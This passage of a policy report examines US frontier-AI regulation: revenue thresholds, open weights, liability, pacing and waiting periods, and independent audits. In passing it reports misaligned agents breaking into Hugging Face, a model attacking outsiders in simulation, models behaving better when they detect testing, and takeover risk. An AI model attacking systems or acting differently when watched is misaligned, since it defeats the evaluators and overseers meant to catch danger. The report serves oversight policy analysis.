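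This hardly matters to a fast-growing company. A firm growing by 50% a year goes from $500 million to $550 million in annual revenue in less than three months, and Anthropic currently earns $500 million in under three days. A firm growing by 5% a year would take about two years and might well limit its sales or decide against training a frontier model, but few firms that train such models grow that slowly. The laws also give firms time to prepare because they count the previous calendar year's revenue, so a firm that crosses the threshold in March has until the following January.

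The rule on affiliates might have more effect, since it counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer. If a bank with $10 billion in revenue bought a small laboratory that had trained a frontier model, the laboratory would become a large frontier developer the following January. A minority investment that gave the bank no control would not change the laboratory's status. Without the rule, Google could avoid being classed as a large frontier developer by putting its models in a subsidiary with no revenue. But the rule also makes a small laboratory slightly less attractive to buyers from outside the industry.

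A legislature can phase in the requirements. Audits could start with one narrow review at $500 million in revenue and reach full scope at several billion, or a fee could rise with revenue and pay for the audits. Wired-GOV's *EU simplification agenda* describes a similar approach in the EU, a proposal to extend some of the relief for small firms, including on quality management, to companies with up to 750 staff and €150 million in turnover. The European Commission claimed in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that the wider package could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers much more than AI.

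Revenue thresholds also leave a safety gap. An investor could give a new laboratory several billion dollars to train a powerful model, and the laboratory would face only the lighter duties until its revenue reached the threshold. A threshold based on spending would cover that laboratory and still exempt small firms.

### Developers who publish their weights

The state thresholds don't distinguish between a model that runs on its developer's servers and one that anyone can download, so they exempt a small open-weight developer but not a large one such as Meta. Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year and could easily afford an audit, but it would have difficulty with duties that require control over a model after its weights are published, such as watching for misuse or withdrawing the model after an accident.

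Broad rules would probably do most to entrench large firms if they required developers to be able to withdraw a model. This would in effect forbid open weights above the threshold, whatever the developer's size. Start-ups and foreign firms that now run downloaded models on their own computers would then have to buy access at the prices sellers set. Townhall's article warns that Washington could preserve the lead of closed models in this way, though it assumes that open models would otherwise catch up.

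The same loss of control is also dangerous. If testers find that a model can break into well-defended networks, publishing its weights gives that ability to everyone permanently. A narrow rule could restrict the publication of weights only for models that fail a specified test. That would still hurt an open developer at the frontier more than a closed one, which could sell the same model with filters. Protecting third parties may be worth that disadvantage, but lawmakers should acknowledge it.

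American rules would also do little about Chinese models that are already available for download. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any major developer whose models people in those states can use. But collecting a fine from a Chinese laboratory without American offices would be difficult. Chinese open models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American ones, and a congressional report in November 2026 urged the United States to build its own open models. If strict rules made American companies stop publishing weights, small businesses would probably turn to the Chinese models, which would help neither safety nor competition among American developers.

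### Liability and federal law

Critics of audits often prefer liability. It needs no threshold, and a careful start-up that harms nobody might pay very little. *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal law in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would keep AI subject to ordinary common-law liability, whereas American law has long shielded websites from suits over their users' posts. The proposal would add only a duty of transparency for frontier developers.

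Liability also affects large and small firms differently. Insurance and legal defence have fixed costs, and a small firm can lose a year's profit defending a suit even if it wins. A start-up with few assets has less to lose from a catastrophe because it can go bankrupt, so customers who want to recover their losses may prefer a supplier that can afford to pay. Websites that worried about the GDPR chose large vendors, and the same caution could favour large AI companies even without new regulation.

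Townhall's article criticized Amodei's September essay for leaving out product liability. Amodei addressed the omission in November, writing that "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". This is a substantial concession, because a legal shield would have been the most valuable thing an established firm could get in exchange for accepting audits. A start-up below the threshold could not have earned one.

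Companies that accept regulation often want a single federal standard instead of many state laws. Suppose ten states each required a different $2 million audit. The $20 million total would be 4% of revenue for a firm just over the threshold and 0.04% for a firm with $50 billion in revenue, so a single standard helps the smallest covered firms most. For now the saving would be small, because the three state laws use nearly the same definitions. Illinois lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal framework, if Congress creates one.

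A federal standard that states may not exceed would save the most money, but it would also stop states from correcting a weak federal law. Illinois modeled its law on California's and added audits within a year, which such a standard would have prevented. Companies would also have only one legislature to persuade, and large companies are better at that than small ones.

Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. He opposed a 2025 attempt to block state laws without replacing them with federal rules. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models, but would accept federal law overriding state law on more ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Under a federal minimum, a developer could still face ten different audits. Congress could reduce that risk by making states accept one federal audit for the duties that state and federal law share,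 so that a developer would pay separately only for what a state had added.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). The bill would still need the signature of President Trump, who has ordered his administration to curtail state AI laws. State laws will therefore probably remain the main binding American rules on frontier developers through 2027.

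## Coordinated pacing: thresholds, waiting periods and the problem of going first

The American state laws require frontier developers to publish plans, report incidents and, in Illinois, undergo audits, but they don't limit how fast anyone may build the next model. A developer that wants to slow down must do it alone or persuade its rivals to join. Most proposals for coordinated pacing are based on the belief that no company will slow down alone for long.

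### Why a firm avoids waiting alone

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to delay work on their next model. Points stand for everything a firm cares about, including its profits and its own safety. If both wait, each gets 5 points, because their models are safer and neither falls behind the other. If both race, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 6 and the firm that waited gets 1.

| | Firm B waits | Firm B races |
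|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| Firm A races | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing earns a firm 6 instead of 5 if its rival waits, and 3 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both waited. A mutual promise to wait doesn't help, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

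If an authority reliably takes 3 points from any firm that races, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, waiting earns 5 points and racing earns 3. If the rival races, waiting earns 1 point and racing earns nothing. Both firms therefore wait, and neither is penalized.

The penalty has this effect only if it is enforced reliably. If the authority catches half of the firms that race, a penalty of 3 points becomes an average loss of 1.5. A firm would then wait if it expected its rival to wait, but race if it expected its rival to race, so a rumour could restart the race. At that penalty, the authority must catch more than two in three offenders for waiting to be the better choice whatever the rival does. The size of the penalty also matters, and the Illinois law's maximum fine is less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

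Firms that face the same choice repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without an authority to enforce it. A firm that breaks a promise to wait gains one point once, then loses two points in every later round if its rival stops waiting too. That loss deters only a firm that expects the later rounds to matter. If racing now could produce an AI that does all the research, a firm might expect to get too far ahead for its rival's response to hurt it.

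The two leading American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have both made their safety rules depend partly on what competitors do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already changed its safety framework in 2025, reserving the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

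A promise to be careful only while others are is reasonable in this game, because a company that waits alone does worst. But each company judges for itself whether its rival has been careless, so one questionable release could free both from their promises.

The game exaggerates how reluctant firms are to accept short delays. Anthropic held back Mythos and OpenAI interrupted its training in August without a binding agreement between them. The game fits long delays better, since a company could lose its lead during one. It also assumes that both firms prefer waiting together to racing together. A company that thinks the dangers are exaggerated doesn't have this preference and would slow down only if forced.

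### From an open letter to a draft law

In July 2026, employees of every American frontier company published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. By August it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it.

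Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an innovation-policy think tank, found three implicit claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be very risky, and that being able to slow down is a good response. In a sequel written with colleagues, they concluded that the first claim has empirical support, but thought it less clear how much automation would speed up progress or how severe the risks would be.

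Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. He had two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because developers were increasingly using it to build the next generation, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
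3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, especially China, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked, because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks.

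By 30 November, when he published the second essay, Amodei was asking for legislation. Diario TI reports that he no longer considers self-regulation sufficient, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and drugs. The law he outlined has five principles:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and reports serious incidents.
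2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and the government can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A waiting period limits how soon a more capable model can help to build its successor.
5. The government blocks the training or use of models above certain levels of capability unless their developers' safety measures have improved to match.

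The fifth principle uses thresholds. Amodei prefers them to a limit on computing power, but he proposed no values and would let a qualified agency set them. Rodriguez explains that thresholds are appealing because a company with a difficult fault waits only until it has repaired it, and a company that can show its model is safe hardly waits at all.

Thresholds depend on tests, though, and tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. OpenAI's tests could show that Astra was dangerously good at hacking, but Apollo's could not show that its good behaviour was genuine. A regulator would therefore often know when to stop a developer without knowing when to let it continue. Rodriguez notes that thresholds can also take effect too late, because a model has to exist before anyone can find that it has crossed one, and thieves could steal it in the meantime.

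Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose that once automated research crosses a threshold, the government should encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages, partly because governments may regulate badly. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people haven't yet agreed on what pacing would involve, so opponents attack versions that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that their own versions wouldn't bring.

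### Rival designs for a waiting period

The waiting period is the most concrete of Amodei's proposals. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Developers have done this in small ways for years, for instance by having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei worries about the extreme case, in which each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding.

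Under his proposal, a company that had trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still sell the new model and use it for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Amodei describes as an experiment and not a permanent commitment. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against the reverse, in which a developer postpones public release but keeps building and using models internally.

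In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much stricter rule, under which AI research could use only models trained at least nine months earlier. It has no exception for models that are only slightly better than the last, so nobody needs to measure how capable a model is. It also covers models that a company buys from a competitor. If the rule bound only a model's own developer, OpenAI could use a new Claude for research on the day it went on sale, while Anthropic waited. A nine-month rule would slow researchers much more, since nine months is several model generations at the current pace.

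Anna Wang, who posts as annawang, designed her scheme to be enforceable. Changing a model's weights changes its hash, so an auditor with the hash on file could check which model the staff were using. Her rule bars all internal work except safety testing, so the auditor would not have to decide whether a particular task counted as AI research.

Her scheme also covers developers who improve a model in many small steps. A family of models falls under the rule as soon as one checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each checkpoint were compared only with the one before it, a developer could make large capability gains without ever triggering the rule. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance a repaired model needed to stop a harmful one.

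| Design | What has to wait | Length of the wait | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Use of a significantly more capable model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | Safety work |
| Anthropic's experiment | Use of its new frontier models in AI research | 14 days | Not a permanent commitment |
| Lifland and colleagues | Any AI help with AI research | Nine months from training | None in the short statement of the rule |
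| annawang | All internal use of a covered checkpoint | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 | Safety testing; a named checkpoint in an emergency |

### How much time a 60-day wait would buy

Amodei hopes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His waiting period alone would probably add much less time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group. The model simulates how quickly AI progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research.

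The effect is limited because research doesn't stop during the wait. Staff use the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Suppose the newest model lets a laboratory work three times as fast as it would without AI, and a model two months older lets it work 2.7 times as fast. Using the older model makes the laboratory 10% slower, so a year's worth of progress takes about 40 days longer. As AI does more of the research, two months make a bigger difference. If the loss of speed rose to 25%, the same progress would take about 120 days longer. A 60-day wait can therefore delay progress by more than 60 days in total, but by far less than stopping work for 60 days with every new model would.

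Longer waits also seem to produce less delay per day of waiting, with about 2.6 days for the 14-day wait and 2.1 for the 60-day wait. Even if the 60-day rate held for longer waits, a full year of delay would take a wait of nearly six months, and a nine-month rule would produce at most about a year and a half of delay. These are crude extrapolations, but they suggest that a waiting period alone could give Amodei the time he wants only if it were close to nine months.

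Lifland reached similar figures for the same proposal. He estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. For a 14-day wait, he estimated delays of two and four weeks, respectively. The agreement is weak confirmation because both sets of estimates come from the same model.

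Lifland assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. He called these assumptions generous. No new law could take effect so soon, and Amodei's rule covers only significantly more capable models. The median forecast of Lifland's group is that AI will be able to do nearly all white-collar work by July 2027. On that timeline, a law passed that autumn would come too late to delay the milestone.

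The forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI learns to judge which research is worth doing. In a variation of the group's model, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separated two kinds of judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, a skill AI can learn from results. The second is knowing whether a better test score means a better model, which is much harder to check. In this version, AI reaches the white-collar milestone in June 2027 if it improves at the second as fast as at the first, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that speed.

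The 20 months between those dates are almost five times the delay a 60-day wait would cause. In the slower case, Congress would have time to act, and developers would have many more months to improve their safety measures whether or not they waited. The waiting period would matter most in the fast case, where there is the least time to introduce it.

A limit on computing power might provide more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. The government would then cap the share that goes to research on new capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a delay of one year. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to about 19%, and the share serving customers rises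 from 19% to 51%.

Such a cap would slow the experiments themselves, whereas a waiting period only makes researchers use a slightly weaker assistant. It could also benefit customers for a while by freeing capacity to run existing models. The usual objection to computing limits is that engineers learn to do more with less, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model it released in early 2025. This should weaken a cap on research less than a cap on the size of one training run, because finding such improvements also takes experiments. But the one-year estimate comes from the same group as the takeoff model, and that group thinks a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

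### Competition law

Antitrust law may prevent the companies from agreeing on any of this by themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge some agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Others, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning regardless of their effects.

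A promise to slow down together could look like such a restriction. If a court agreed, Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety argument probably wouldn't save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, but the two-firm game would be unchanged because each could still race. A binding limit on each firm's speed would solve that problem, but it is also the part of the agreement that courts are most likely to strike down.

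The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research partial protection. Companies would also have to consider their duties to shareholders and private lawsuits. Amodei acknowledged in September that coordination might need government mediation or a waiver of competition law. Sacks had that kind of request in mind when he accused the laboratories of wanting to form a cartel.

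A statute avoids most of the difficulty. If Congress orders each developer to wait 60 days, the companies have made no agreement with one another, and the government decides how long the wait lasts and whom it covers. Anthropic's 14-day wait is also safe, because a company may slow its own research without asking anyone. But a legal limit on speed would protect the leading companies from one another's competition just as an agreement would, so the agency that sets the wait would need to review it regularly and be able to shorten it.

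### Checking compliance and defining safety work

To enforce a waiting period, somebody has to know when the developer finished a model, who is using it and for what. Filing hashes establishes when the model was finished. To find out who is using it, embedded evaluators could check the logs that record which model handles each internal request. A company would have trouble hiding a forbidden model from outsiders in its offices if all its researchers used it, but a handful of researchers using it quietly would be much harder to catch.

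Employees could help expose a serious breach, since many would know about it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might support legal protection for AI staff who report wrongdoing. In the two-firm game, waiting was the better choice in every case only if the authority caught more than two-thirds of offenders. Frequent checks and protected informants might achieve that rate inside American companies. The same rule would be very hard to enforce on a laboratory that admits no inspectors.

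Establishing what staff are using the model for is harder. Amodei would let companies use a model for safety work during its waiting period, which makes sense because the wait is meant to give safety research time to catch up. But safety work can also have commercial value. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, and a tool that finds faults in one training run makes the next run cheaper. A company could honestly classify much of its research as safety work, and a dishonest company could classify even more of it that way.

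Wang's narrower exception, for safety testing only, would be easier to enforce, but it would stop alignment researchers from using their best AI assistant. Under Larsen and Dean's cap, an auditor would still have to decide which computing counts as capabilities research.

One possible compromise would let safety staff use the new model freely during the wait, but keep any code or data it produced out of the next frontier model's training until the wait was over. Evaluators could check this by tracing what went into a training run, which seems easier than judging the purpose of every request. Researchers would still remember what they had learned, so the next model would get some of the benefit anyway.

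### Rivals in China

American law can't penalize a Chinese laboratory, so the problem of going first also arises between countries. If only the Americans waited, Chinese developers would gain on them, though a four-month slowdown might shorten the American lead by only about two months because Chinese developers would have less to copy. That would allow a waiting period of 60 or 90 days, but not a slowdown of several years.

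Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that months are the wrong measure of the American lead. He puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. As AI does more of the research, more computers mean more artificial researchers and more experiments running in parallel, so the country with more computers could slow down now and speed up later. He says this could fail if China pooled its computers while American companies kept theirs apart, if export controls collapsed, or if the United States lost its lead by accident.

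ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so American laboratories could give up a large share of their computers and lose less ground than one would expect. Both arguments depend on keeping the chips out of China. Amodei would also limit China's remote access to data centres abroad.

Because the waiting period doesn't delay sales, a Chinese laboratory that got access through a reseller could use a new Claude for its own research while Anthropic's researchers were still waiting. A longer wait would make this worse unless Anthropic also delayed the release or kept such customers out. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning to make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this cut the data available to copiers by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find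 ways around it.

### The charge that pacing is too weak

Many critics of Amodei's plan want a longer or complete stop. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. The estimates above partly support him, because a four-month delay in a process that may take a year or two would leave most of the acceleration in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry more about the thresholds. They think companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval", because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become.

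Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic means them. The only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft in October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when the model threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since said that passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. Bullock says an easy test would be for somebody to write the strong bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

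Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and that the government should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have American companies resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. According to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

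In July, Lifland's group published a plan for a joint American and Chinese pause of about two years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The objection is partly fair, since the plan needs two rival governments to trust each other's inspections. But in September the United States and China agreed on a line for reporting AI incidents, which is a very small step in the same direction.

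Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, thinks its benefits are too great to forgo, and believes developers can learn to build it safely. Leicht adds that a country that paused might lose ground and have to restart from a worse position. Under pacing, a government could instead speed development up or slow it down as the risks became clearer.

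Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long safety research needs. Amodei expects a year or two to make a large difference, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far longer than any American lead would allow, so he considers an agreement with China unavoidable. Domestic rules might be enough if Amodei is right, provided they go well beyond a 60-day wait, but if Lifland is right, the waiting period is mainly useful as practice. Neither has much evidence, because nobody has yet succeeded or failed at aligning a superintelligent model.

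In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further than either of them by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulation. The ban has the same measurement problem as Amodei's thresholds, because a developer might learn that a model had crossed the line only after training it. The pause avoids that problem by stopping development earlier, but it would also prevent the development of harmless models.

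The bill's supporters have public opinion partly on their side. Wiblin cites polls in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% say too slowly, and about four in five want safety rules even if they slow development, though people who want safety rules may not want a ban. President Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI regulation and can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted for a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them.

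## Where agreement on independent evaluation ends

President Trump opposes pacing, but on 29 September 2026 he signed a one-page accord in which six technology companies promised to let outsiders audit their safety controls. Some people who want no new AI laws support outside evaluation, and so do some who want to stop AI development. They disagree about what should follow a bad result, and about whether anyone should slow development when evaluators find nothing wrong.

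### Evaluation, blocking power and pacing

An evaluation produces information about a model. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra often attacked outsiders in a simulation did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

Pacing limits how fast models improve. An evaluation can hold back a particular model because of what evaluators find, but a 60-day waiting period would apply to every developer the law covered, even if evaluators had found no fault in any of their models.

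A blocking power lies between them. The government needs a finding about a particular model before it can act, but once it acts, the developer has to obey. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a power of this kind modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States and can ground them. It would work as follows:

1. A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
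2. A qualified outsider tests the model for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.
3. The government considers the assessment, and can block or reverse the model's release if the risk is unacceptable.

The power would cover only those four risks, and Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The suspension of Fable 5 in the same month shows why such limits matter because, according to Anthropic, officials had described their evidence only verbally.

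Until 2026, Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws, because Amodei feared that lawmakers who wrote detailed safety rules too early would target the wrong risks. He says Anthropic's own voluntary rules have had this problem. With a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort can easily go into those that turn out to matter very little. Aviation regulators know fairly well what to test because they have decades of crashes to learn from. AI testers have much less experience, and AI models, unlike aircraft, can behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

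An aviation-style power slows a developer only when its model fails a test. If the model passes, the developer can release it and use it to start on the next one the same day. The capability thresholds that Amodei added in November come closer to pacing, because every developer that reached a threshold would have to stop there until its safety measures caught up.

### Who supports what

Someone who endorses a slogan gives up nothing. A company that makes a commitment gives outsiders something to check, although it can withdraw it later. Supporting a specific bill is the strongest of the three, because the law, if passed, would still bind the company after its chief executive changed his mind.

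Musk illustrates the difference. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and less than four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reported that he replied "Dario is right" when Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. But Musk means withholding some capabilities from the public, which is a release delay in this report's terms, and he thinks research is unlikely to slow.

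Altman went further by pledging to admit embedded evaluators, which OpenAI has since partly done. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI also supported both of the state's September bills on AI auditors and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. That phrase could equally mean compulsory tests for powerful models or a limit on building them, so OpenAI's support for evaluation is much clearer than its support for pacing.

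Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, welcomed the accord's controls and audits as "a significant positive step". Meta's earlier delay of its Muse model applied to one product and doesn't commit Meta to wait when others do. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that frontier developers train on. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, so the accord records the company's commitment but doesn't establish what Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks about pacing.

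Trump wrote in September that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that more guardrails could cost the country its lead over China. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Yet in June, Trump's officials had forced Fable 5 off the market. He seems to accept that a president may block a model but to reject a law setting out when.

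Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump's June order sought a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The arrangement is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). A month of testing before release can delay customers' access, but the developer can still use the model in the meantime.

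China's government controls AI releases at home, requiring security assessments and algorithm filings for certain generative AI services, mostly to control content and protect social stability, according to the opinion piece in Observer. The piece also reports Chinese concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up. This is a columnist's summary, which is weaker evidence than an official text. The suspicion is understandable, though, since Amodei wants both pacing and tighter limits on China's chips.

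| | Outside evaluation | Power to block a model | Slower development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Commitment; supports a law | Supports a law | 14-day wait at Anthropic; supports a law |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Commitment; supports laws | Wants mandatory federal requirements, details unclear | Endorses the slogan |
| Musk (xAI) | Commitment, through the accord | Not in the accord | Endorses the slogan; expects research to continue |
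| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Commitment, through the accord | Not in the accord | Not in the accord; delayed one Meta release |
| Pichai (Google) and Huang (Nvidia) | Commitment, through the accord | Not in the accord | Not in the accord |
| Trump | Endorses voluntary audits | Used existing powers; opposes new ones | Opposes |
| Chinese government | Requires assessments of some services | Controls deployment of those services | Suspects American motives |

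Much of this pattern arises because independent evaluation demands less of a company than pacing does. An evaluation takes days or weeks, and a company can allow one without asking its rivals to do anything. Pacing puts the company's lead at risk, works only if rivals join, and could look like a cartel. The accord did not require its signatories to accept any of these drawbacks.

There is also a more principled reason to support evaluation but not a waiting period. Someone who trusts the tests to reveal a danger in time to act on it sees no need to slow anyone down before then. People who think the tests miss a great deal will want more time whatever the results, even if they agree completely about the value of letting METR into Anthropic's offices.

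### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord's subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed in Altman's place, and Amodei signed for Anthropic. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

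1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment for abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

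The promise to control models during training is useful because the Hugging Face attack came from models under test. But the auditor's job is to check the controls, and a weak monitoring system can work exactly as designed. The auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings or hold a model back while it fixes a fault. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

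The arrangement is voluntary. The signatories accept only that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law, and Trump described it as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm compares it to the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from a similar group of companies in 2023. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the same steps. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, whose report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027.

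The accord doesn't limit the speed of development. Its closest provision is a promise that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Even those meetings might cause legal trouble, since Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A shared auditing standard doesn't restrict what anyone produces, so it should be easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, but the companies' lawyers will probably want to keep the two subjects separate.

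### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires the agency to set up a public register and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from conducting a covered audit. The legislators argued that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own products. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

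Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the chapter cannot be read as requiring an audit before a developer develops or operates a model in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls his law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier, stronger version proposed a state safety commission and included an instruction to write minimum standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed both, but still opposed the bill.

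A verification organisation may take payment from the developer it assesses, but the payment must be at market rates and can't depend on the result. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture is an embedded evaluator at Anthropic and also runs a joint business group with the company, so the state might well object if Anthropic hired Accenture for a covered audit.

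A covered audit assesses only whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. An auditor might check, for example, whether Anthropic follows the safety plan that California already requires it to publish. AISI's evaluators, by contrast, try to find out what the model itself will do.

The laws do give developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If somebody sues over harm from a model, the developer's having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* advises investors to ask whether a company has had an audit and to follow up if it has not. If enough buyers and investors asked, a company without an audit would look like it was hiding something. But a company that expected a bad report might still avoid an audit, because a plaintiff could use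 any warning it ignored against it.

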